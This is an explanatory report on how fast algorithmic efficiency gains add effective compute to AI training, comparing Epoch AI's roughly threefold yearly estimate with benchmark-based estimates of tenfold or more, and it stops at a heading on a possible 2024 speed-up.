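# How fast algorithmic efficiency gains add effective compute to AI training, and whether they extend to reinforcement learning on mathematics

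## What effective compute means and how a yearly rate is calculated

AI models generally perform better when their training uses more arithmetic, or compute. Developers have also learned to get the same performance from less compute through better model designs, training methods and data. Effective compute combines both kinds of improvement in one number by treating a better method as extra hardware. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, the same hardware provides twice the effective compute. Researchers' estimates of how fast this gain accumulates range from about 2-fold a year to more than 50-fold.

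### Training compute, scaling laws and the stages of training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. For language models, a rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, was for xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

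A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to its size, data or compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. They shrink so slowly that each further improvement requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount, which is why researchers use factors like "3 times" and plot compute on a logarithmic axis.

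Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including practice on example answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the score. For a mathematics problem, the model writes out a complete attempt and a program compares the final answer with the known one. Both generating the attempts and adjusting the model afterwards use compute.

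### The efficiency gain as a shift of a curve

Take one training recipe, use it at several budgets, and plot performance against training compute. The points trace a rising line. Now improve the recipe, for instance by filtering the training text more carefully. The line moves to the left, because each level of performance now takes less compute. The efficiency gain is the size of that shift: the factor by which the compute for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), sets out the idea in this way and gives the usual definition that follows from it:

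effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

With the same compute budget, the new recipe reaches a higher level of performance. To reach that level, the old recipe would have needed that budget multiplied by the efficiency gain.

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling law, for example, implied that developers should change the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Ho and Besiroglu's team calculate that this change alone cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the day. A budget of 10^24 FLOP spent in the new way was worth 2 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP spent in the old way. Most papers call such gains "algorithmic progress", which is a slightly narrow name. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page also includes improvements in data quality and training techniques, and most estimates cannot separate these from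 better algorithms.

If performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the shift has a simple formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write a model's capability as k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute. The slope k is the capability gained when compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7), and b reflects the quality of the methods. If better methods raise b by Δb, reaching the same capability takes exp(Δb/k) times less compute. Their average value for k is 0.168, so a method that raised capability by 0.168 with the same compute would count as an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on the same scale. Because Δb is divided by k, a given improvement in capability counts as a larger efficiency gain when extra compute helps less.

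The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on that capability scale but uses different units. Epoch AI combines scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number so that researchers can compare models from different years. It chose the arbitrary units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

### From a halving time to a yearly factor

Some papers report the gain as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. With a halving time of h months there are 12/h halvings in a year, so

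yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

A halving time of 8 months means 1.5 halvings a year, which is a yearly gain of 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times. Epoch AI's much-quoted figure of about threefold a year is essentially this number, rounded. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so threefold a year is a halving time of 7.6 months and tenfold is 3.6 months. The time better algorithms take to double effective compute is the same quantity. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports a doubling every 8.95 months, meaning that half the compute suffices after that time, a gain of about 2.5 times a year.

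The conversion also works from a single before-and-after comparison. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed therefore halved about five and a half times in seven years, or once every 15 to 16 months, which is a yearly factor of 1.7. They add that the total would have been 30 if AlexNet's original training had stopped at 62 passes through its data. The yearly factor would then be 1.6, only slightly lower, because the difference is spread over seven years. Over a single year, the same difference would affect the yearly factor in full, and many recent estimates for language models cover only a year or two.

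### Adding the gain to the growth of physical compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, meaning the leading models of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Suppose that efficiency also triples each year. Each operation then achieves as much as three did a year earlier, and there are five times as many operations, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

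The total is sensitive to the efficiency figure:

| Efficiency gain per year | Halving time | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years | Share of growth due to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 10× | 1,000× | 30% |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 15× | about 3,400× | 41% |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 50× | 125,000× | 59% |

The last column compares logarithms, the natural way to split a product into shares. Better methods contribute less than bigger budgets at 2 times a year, but more at 10 times. After three years, a developer's effective compute differs by a factor of 125 between the two assumptions.

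The fivefold growth in physical compute is an average over several years, and recent growth may have been slower. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. For a year like that, the example's figure of 15 for effective compute would be too high even if the 3 for algorithmic efficiency were right.

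### Cheaper chips, cheaper answers and lower prices

Better hardware and better algorithms both make a given model cheaper to train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes hardware progress, which raises the number of FLOP a dollar buys, from algorithmic progress, which raises the performance achieved with each FLOP. In its example, algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 of the same chips two years later.

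Chips also improve, but more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Multiplying the 15 above by 1.49 would count this improvement twice, because growth in physical compute already includes the extra operations that better chips made affordable. Epoch AI's figures are roughly consistent with this. Its dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5 times a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is a little over 5, which is close to the yearly growth in physical compute. The chip figure is useful for calculating costs. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3 times a year and chips 1.49 times, the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls about 4.5 times a year.

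The cost of inference, which is running a finished model to answer questions, follows its own trend. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In one case, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question. These prices depend on chips and on how much sellers can charge, as well as on the efficiency of the models.

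Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate those influences. They found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so competition should keep prices near the cost of the hardware. After dividing out the improvement in chips, they were left with a factor of about 3 a year.

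This gives some support to the threefold estimate for training but does not confirm it, because the operations needed to run a model and the operations needed to train it can move in opposite directions. A developer who trains a small model on far more text than is optimal under a scaling law uses extra training compute to reduce the compute needed for every later answer. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can do the reverse and reach a higher score by using more compute at inference.

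### Catching up and pushing ahead

Suppose one company reaches a benchmark score with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later another company reaches the same score with 10^25. The compute needed to match that score has fallen tenfold. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calls this catch-up progress. It is appealing because anyone can measure it from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. It is also directly relevant to how quickly a capability spreads from the richest developers to everyone else.

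The second company might still be unable to build with 10^26 FLOP what the old methods would have produced with 10^27. Doing so would be frontier progress, which is the efficiency gain available to a developer training the most capable model yet. Forecasting the leading models requires this quantity, but nobody can observe it directly because it depends on a training run that never took place. Scher points out that Hernandez and Brown's comparison with 2012 would require someone in 2012 to have scaled up training massively. Researchers usually estimate the gain instead by training a family of models on one old recipe at several compute budgets, fitting a scaling law, and extrapolating to the untried budget.

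Catch-up can outpace frontier progress because, once a strong model exists, other developers can train smaller ones on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. Ho notes that this breaks the usual reading of effective compute. If the largest model used 10^25 FLOP, distillation will reproduce its abilities with less compute, but it will not make another 10^25 FLOP run produce a better model. Followers also benefit from knowing that a model that strong is possible. Scher also allows for an opposite effect. If extra compute improves frontier models very little, a better method there may be worth an especially large multiple of compute.

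### Why the measure and the date have to be fixed

An efficiency gain is always measured at some level of performance on some test, and the choice of level and test affects the result. Anson Ho's 2024 note *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* discusses the difficulties this creates. For example, models' ability to predict text improved fairly steadily, while the amount of text they can take in at once grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose dramatically after the introduction of FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the main computations in a language model.

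The performance threshold chosen on a single test also affects the estimated rate. Ho observes that in Erdil and Besiroglu's image-classification data, moving the threshold can change the halving time by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why. Early models can reach an easy threshold with a modest increase in compute, so later methods appear to have saved little. Early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard threshold, so nearly all the improvement appears to come from better methods. Fitting a scaling law to the whole dataset avoids picking a threshold, but it assumes that the law has the right form.

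Effective compute compares a training run with the methods of a particular time, so a figure for it has no definite meaning without a reference date. Ho and Besiroglu's team build this date into their equations by multiplying both parameters and data by a factor that equals 1 in the reference year and grows exponentially from there. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 amounts to 9 × 10^26 FLOP by 2024 standards and 81 × 10^26 by 2022 standards.

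Even with both dates fixed, one can measure either how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model or how much less 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model. Ho's note warns that people often conflate the two. Both give the same factor if better methods only shift the curve sideways. If newer methods also make the curve steeper, the factors differ, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured rate then depends strongly on which older algorithm is the reference.

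## The case for about threefold a year

People who give a single number for the yearly efficiency gain usually say threefold. That figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, which draws on eleven years of results. It was easy to believe because researchers had already found broadly similar rates in image recognition and reinforcement learning.

### Earlier measurements in vision, translation and games

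Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gives one of the lowest early rates, about 1.7 times a year. EfficientNet-b0 was the most efficient of the later image classifiers they retrained. It matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. The doubling time barely changed, from 16 months to 17, when they used a harder target, the accuracy of a later network called ResNet-50.

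Machine translation improved much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 translation system three years later with 61 times less compute. Efficiency therefore doubled every six months, or grew fourfold a year.

Hernandez and Brown believe that their method understates progress. It measures gains only after some system has reached the target performance, so it misses whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. They suggest that counting such new capabilities could add another factor of 100 or more, though nobody ran the experiment to test this.

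In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu dropped the fixed target and fitted a single formula to published image classifiers, with terms for compute, the number of training images and the year. They estimated a doubling time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, so the yearly factor could be from 1.4 to 8. They think the AlexNet rate is lower partly because the target was easy, and partly because old designs benefit from modern software libraries when retrained today.

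*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) examines how many samples, or steps of a game or simulation, a program needs to reach a given score. Using training curves from published papers, Dorner found that sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games. On simulated robot-control tasks, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact data on the robot's state, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images. Ho and colleagues later summarized these results as a doubling time of 5 to 18 months.

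Using fewer samples does not always reduce compute, because a program can save samples by using a larger network or by training on each sample several times, and both require extra operations. Some of the improvement also came from tuning. Two of the most sample-efficient Atari results of 2019 used essentially a 2017 algorithm with different settings. Dorner's figures are good evidence that reinforcement learning methods improved quickly in those years, but they are not estimates of the efficiency gain in training compute.

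### Adding the date to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues applied Erdil and Besiroglu's approach to language. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, including 25 they tested themselves. The results were perplexity scores on three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia, and the older Penn Treebank. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as if 20 tokens were equally likely.

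The age of these tests is an advantage because researchers reported perplexity on them throughout the period, whereas most benchmarks last only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. The team had the required score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text for 231 models. They kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 of these.

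Ho and colleagues then took the ordinary scaling law and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the date when a model appeared, in years, and Y₀ is the reference year. The constants a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If b were 0.7, each token of training text would be as useful as two tokens were a year earlier, because exp(0.7) is about 2. E is again the loss that scaling cannot remove, A and B set the size of the other two terms, and α and β determine how quickly those terms shrink. In effect, the fit compares models of different dates after adjusting for their size and training data, and attributes the remaining improvement to better methods.

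Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rate of effective compute is a + b, and

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / (a + b)

The central estimates in the first version of the paper work out to roughly a = 0.06 and b = 0.90. They sum to 0.96, which gives a yearly factor of exp(0.96), or 2.6, and a halving time of 8.7 months. Taken literally, these values imply that nearly all the gain came from using each token of text more efficiently. Erdil and Besiroglu had found the opposite for images, where better methods mostly saved compute rather than data.

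The split between a and b is not reliable, however. When the team refitted the formula to resampled data, one tended to rise as the other fell, and only the combined rate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Anson Ho, writing two years later in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters, though the total was much more stable.

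### Choosing among 90 formulas

There is no agreed formula for how better methods reduce the loss, so Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions. In some, only parameter efficiency or only data efficiency improved. Others had separate exponents for each benchmark, and a few had exponents that changed over time. The team chose among them using leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each formula to every language model except one, predicting the score of the one left out, and repeating this for each model.

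Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each benchmark, but the same exponents and rate of progress for all three. It leaves out E, which they could not estimate well and which had little effect on the halving time. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores. One other version had a smaller prediction error, 0.0485 against 0.0486, but needed two more constants and gave a separate rate of progress for each benchmark.

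This procedure guards against choosing a convenient formula that fits badly, but it is less useful for deciding between formulas that all fit well. Versions with other kinds of scaling exponents, including changing ones, typically accounted for 88% to 91% of the variation, nearly as much as the preferred version. The historical data are therefore compatible with both fixed and changing exponents. If exponents change, the performance curve gets steeper, and better methods save more compute in larger training runs.

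### A halving time of about eight months

The paper's numbers differ somewhat between the original version from March 2024 and the one published at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

| Version | Formulas included | Median halving time | Uncertainty range | Yearly factor at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 2.7× |
| March 2024 | Ten best | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 2.9× |
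| NeurIPS 2024 | Preferred | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months | 3.9× |
| NeurIPS 2024 | All those compared | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months | 3.0× |

Both abstracts round the result to "approximately every 8 months". In the conference version, the text and table give 6.1 months for the preferred formula and 7.5 for the whole set, but a chart legend swaps the two figures. The text also describes the last range as a 95% interval, while the abstract of Ho and colleagues gives 2 to 22 months as a 90% interval. Despite these inconsistencies, the central estimate stays near threefold a year. All four medians lie between 2.7 and 3.9 times a year, though the range around them widened considerably between versions.

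Several checks support the central value. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, which affects their perplexity, but when Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size, the halving time was 8.0 months. Researchers may also have gradually adopted test procedures that give better results. However, the fitted rate corresponds to a fall in perplexity of about 10% a year, which Ho and colleagues consider too large for changes in test procedure to explain.

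They also tried a cruder method that does not need a scaling law. They picked a well-known model, found later models with about the same perplexity, and tracked how much compute those had used. The compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months (a factor of 4.1 a year), compared with 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher (3.3 a year) and 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM (1.7 a year). The team does not rely on these estimates, because each is based on few models and the choice of target changes the rate by a factor of 2.5. Still, it is reassuring that such a simple method gives yearly factors both above and below three.

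A threefold gain each year would be fast compared with most of computer science. Ho and colleagues surveyed other fields and found that better algorithms often have the same effect as doubling the available compute every one to two years. Rapid, steady improvement in algorithms does have a precedent, though. Hernandez and Brown cite an unusually long record for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimization problem common in industry, where commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, or almost twofold a year.

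The estimate is an average over 2012 to 2023, so it is a poor guide to the rate in any particular year. Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year, which they varied between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was large only with the 2017 cutoff. They had too little data to detect a modest acceleration.

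The models in the dataset were also small by current standards. Of those with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50,000 times the top of that range. Applying the threefold figure to today's largest training runs therefore assumes that the same rate holds far outside the data.

### How a threefold gain becomes 22,000-fold

Ho and colleagues calculate that better pre-training methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. Tripling every year for nine years gives a similar factor, about 20,000. But the total depends heavily on the halving time. Different versions of the same paper give median halving times of 8.4 and 6.1 months for the preferred formula, which over nine years produce factors of about 7,400 and 210,000.

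Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, and the team notes that their dataset has no example of even a 10,000-fold one, so the total is an extrapolation from many smaller comparisons. They would not expect a direct example, because early researchers did not train their models with anything like today's compute. The team also warns against concluding that a tiny model trained with every modern method could now match a much larger old one. Some methods only help at large scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later attributed most of a gain of about this size to two innovations.

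Physical compute grew even more over the same period, by a factor of about a million according to the paper. Multiplying the two factors gives about a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for slightly under two-thirds of that increase.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each source contributed to the fall in perplexity between two particular models. Each contribution depends on the order of the changes, since doubling the training data, for instance, may help a large model more than a small one. The team therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each source's contribution over every possible order.

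By this measure, better algorithms produced 5% to 40% of the improvement, and scaling up models and data produced the rest. Algorithms contributed 19% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network (an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time) and GPT-3, and 5% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-2, released a year later.

The share due to algorithms fell over time. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because spending on compute grew faster, since they see no clear drop in the rate of algorithmic progress after the transformer arrived. The share can be small even with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms if physical compute is growing faster still.

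### The value of the transformer

Ho and colleagues used the same data to estimate the effect of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which replaced recurrent networks as the standard design for language models. The dataset contains 103 transformers and 127 models of other kinds. They added a constant to their formula that lowers the predicted loss by a fixed percentage if a model is a transformer. The best-fitting reduction was 4.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

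Loss falls so slowly with extra compute that achieving this seemingly small improvement by scaling alone would take much more compute. The team estimates that, at a budget of 10^25 FLOP, a non-transformer model would need 7.2 times as much compute to match a transformer, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

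Epoch AI's own summary of the paper also estimates that the 2022 scaling law, which changed the balance between model size and training text, was worth 8 to 16 months of average progress. On these figures, the transformer and the scaling law together account for roughly three of the nine years of progress. The estimate may understate the transformer's contribution, because transformers handle long passages better than recurrent networks do and the analysis did not control for the length of text each model could use. The value of an innovation can also depend heavily on the task and on the older system chosen for comparison, as in translation, where Hernandez and Brown measured a 61-fold gain.

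### How Epoch AI has published the figure

In 2024 Epoch AI presented the result as progress equivalent to doubling computational power every 5 to 14 months. An earlier version of its trends page expressed this as a headline rate of 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 6. That range is close to the interval for the preferred formula in the first version of the paper, where halving times of 14.3 to 4.5 months convert to 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

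Epoch AI's trends page no longer has a headline rate for software efficiency. The version updated on November 5, 2026 has headline figures for model capabilities, growth in new computing capacity, training compute, data-center construction time, the largest data center and chip performance per dollar. It mentions software efficiency as one of the causes of progress but gives no yearly rate for it. Epoch AI's separate page collecting its work on AI software progress has no headline rate either.

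Ho now thinks the evidence is too weak to state any rate with confidence, and his own best guess is about 10 times a year. His February 2026 article for Epoch AI still lists the 2024 result as 3 times a year, but with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, recalculated from updated data. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, had also found a bug in the original code, but fixing it changed the results very little.

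That guess covers all of training, including post-training. The 2024 paper measured only pre-training and deliberately left out techniques such as teaching a pre-trained model to reason step by step. Both numbers could therefore be right if post-training has recently improved faster than pre-training did on average between 2012 and 2023.

### Agreement from industry and use in policy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has access to internal results that outside researchers lack. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) starts from the AlexNet study's estimate of 1.68 times a year, says that progress has probably sped up a lot since then, and guesses that the rate is now "maybe ~4x/year". He attributes this rate to many separate discoveries. He says leading companies regularly find small improvements that multiply efficiency by about 1.2, sometimes medium ones that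 double it, and occasionally large ones that multiply it by about 10. Four small improvements and one medium one would be enough for a fourfold gain.

Amodei's fourfold rate may be even closer to three than it seems, because it may include gains from hardware. He objects that 1.68 leaves out hardware, counts new generations of chips among the things that shift the curve, and later uses fourfold as the yearly fall in the cost of training. If his rate does include hardware, dividing it by Epoch AI's estimate that chips' performance per dollar improves 1.49 times a year leaves about 2.7 times a year for algorithms and data.

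Amodei used this rate to argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek had not made an unexpected leap. DeepSeek-V3 appeared roughly a year after comparable American models, so he expected it to be three to four times cheaper to train. It was also somewhat weaker, a difference he estimated at a factor of two in compute, so a training cost about eight times lower would have been normal.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, compares three halving times: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months from Amodei, and 7½ months from the study of falling prices by Gundlach and colleagues. The figures are close, but this may be a coincidence because they measure different things. Epoch AI's is for the training compute needed to reach a given perplexity, Amodei's appears to be for the cost of training a model of a given ability, and Gundlach and colleagues' is based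 on what companies charge to run models.

A more direct comparison uses two OpenAI models. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, despite using about the same training compute. Epoch AI estimates how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models. The result implies efficiency gains of 2 to 5 times a year. The same article lists a 2025 statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that also has a central value of 3, with a range of 2 to 40.

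Anthropic's safety policy also contains a threefold estimate, but for post-training. Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning, and Ho doubts that the company meant it seriously. If it were right and multiplied with a threefold gain in pre-training, the total would be ninefold a year, so it should not count as a second source for a threefold total.

Policy analysts have mostly adopted the estimate without taking their own measurements. RAND's commentary on American export controls, *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), applies the eight-month halving time to the previous 12 years. That makes 18 halvings, or a factor of about 262,000, which is more than ten times the total in the original paper and exceeds anything researchers have observed by even more.

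The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, states that studies of language models suggest a gain of 3 times a year but cannot rule out rates from 2 to 6. These numbers match those on Epoch AI's old trends page, and Ho was a member of the report's writing group. The report adds that at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The upper end of its own range implies a larger reduction, since a gain of 6 times a year compounds to about 1,300 times over four years. Over the same period, gains of 2 and 3 times a year compound to 16 and 81 times.

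## The case for tenfold a year or more

The threefold estimate covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023 and is based on how well models predict text. Researchers who have since compared newer models by benchmark scores mostly find faster gains, with central estimates from about 5 to 60 times a year. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which explains part of the difference. Developers have relied on post-training much more since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

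### The least compute needed for each score

The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher wanted the most intuitive measure of catch-up progress, so in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* he combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

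Scher picks a score, such as 20, and goes through the models in order of release, keeping each one that scored at least that high with less training compute than any earlier model that did so. He then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute against their release dates. Eight models qualify at a score of 20, the first released in March 2023 and the last in July 2025. The line falls by 0.93 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, which means the compute needed to reach that score falls by a factor of 8.6 each year.

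Scher repeated this at every fifth point on the index and got 12 slopes. Only three were below tenfold a year. The median was 16 times a year, so the compute needed for a given score halved about every three months.

The figure in the title is a weighted mean of the slopes. Scher chose the weights by judgment, reasoning that higher capability levels matter more and that developers now rarely build or test very weak models. Scher gave the two lowest levels less weight than those from 15 to 45, and gave no weight to levels from 50 up, each of which had at most two models on its line. The weighted mean was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57 times, which Scher rounds to 60.

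The median is the safer summary, because the weighted mean depends heavily on a score of 45, where the fitted rate is an implausible 30,000 times a year. Without that score, the weighted mean would be about 25 times a year. Taking earlier studies into account as well, Scher's overall guess for catch-up progress is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

As a check, Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one-eleventh as much. At that pace, the gain over a full year would be almost 50-fold.

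However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's benchmarks, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At the prices Scher considers most realistic, running the benchmarks cost about $38 instead of $3.40, an 11-fold increase that matches the 11-fold drop in the cost of training. Reasoning does not explain the whole saving in training, since the two models were already close in ability before post-training.

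Scher counts reasoning as an algorithmic improvement, just as an earlier study would have counted the transformer. He also thinks the cost of running a model is usually too small to matter for the dangerous uses that concern him. That position is reasonable for misuse but less satisfactory for measuring efficiency, because a method that replaces training compute with inference compute saves less compute overall than it saves in training.

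Two features of the data also push the estimate upward. The index gives a lot of weight to recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, so older models look weak for the compute they used. And the compute figures generally cover only pre-training. Scher believes that post-training added less than 10% to the compute for most of these models, but it was a much larger share for some recent ones, including Grok 4.

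### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long. The earliest GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although one was much better than the other. At the other extreme, strong reasoning models would all do nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues solve this problem by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

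score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α determines how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, because otherwise many scales would fit the data equally well. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 83%.

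Two models never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including only models with results on at least four. Their fit of model capabilities doesn't use release dates or training compute. Even so, the estimated capability of the best models rises steadily by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

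The team then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods by modeling capability as k × ln(F) + b. To estimate k, the benefit of extra compute, they needed models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. They found three suitable families, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

With k known, subtracting k × ln(F) from a model's capability gives b, the quality of its methods. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore

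exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

If a developer kept training compute constant, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the observed rise. The rest comes from compute, which has grown fivefold a year (Epoch AI, 2026) and so adds 0.168 × ln(5), or about 0.27 units a year. Because b is defined as the part of the rise not due to compute, overestimating k means underestimating the contribution of methods, and vice versa.

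The team also calculated the rate for a different set of models, those with the highest b at each date. These are the models that got the most out of their compute, whether or not they were the most capable. The central estimate was then about 9 times a year. Both results depend on which Llama family supplies the value of k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain, most capable models | Yearly gain, models with the highest b |
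|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 8× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 30× |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6× | 9× |

Extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, which raises the share of progress attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. The two older model families alone would support a rate of 4 to 8 times a year.

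The main estimate leaves out models known to have been distilled from stronger ones, because their own training compute understates the compute needed to produce them. Including them lowers the rate slightly, to about 5 times a year. This is surprising, because distillation should make models look more efficient. But companies often do not disclose whether they used distillation, so the main estimate may still include some distilled models.

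In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tried essentially the same method as Scher, looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, and found a median gain of about 10 times a year. They consider this method less reliable than their main one because it has so little data. Scher disagrees because the main estimate takes its crucial number from only 12 models, all made by one company. Both criticisms are fair. The direct method needs no assumption about how capability depends on compute, but a few unusual models can determine its result. The statistical method uses more of the data but relies on a value of k that differs substantially between similar model families.

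### A possible speed-up in 2024

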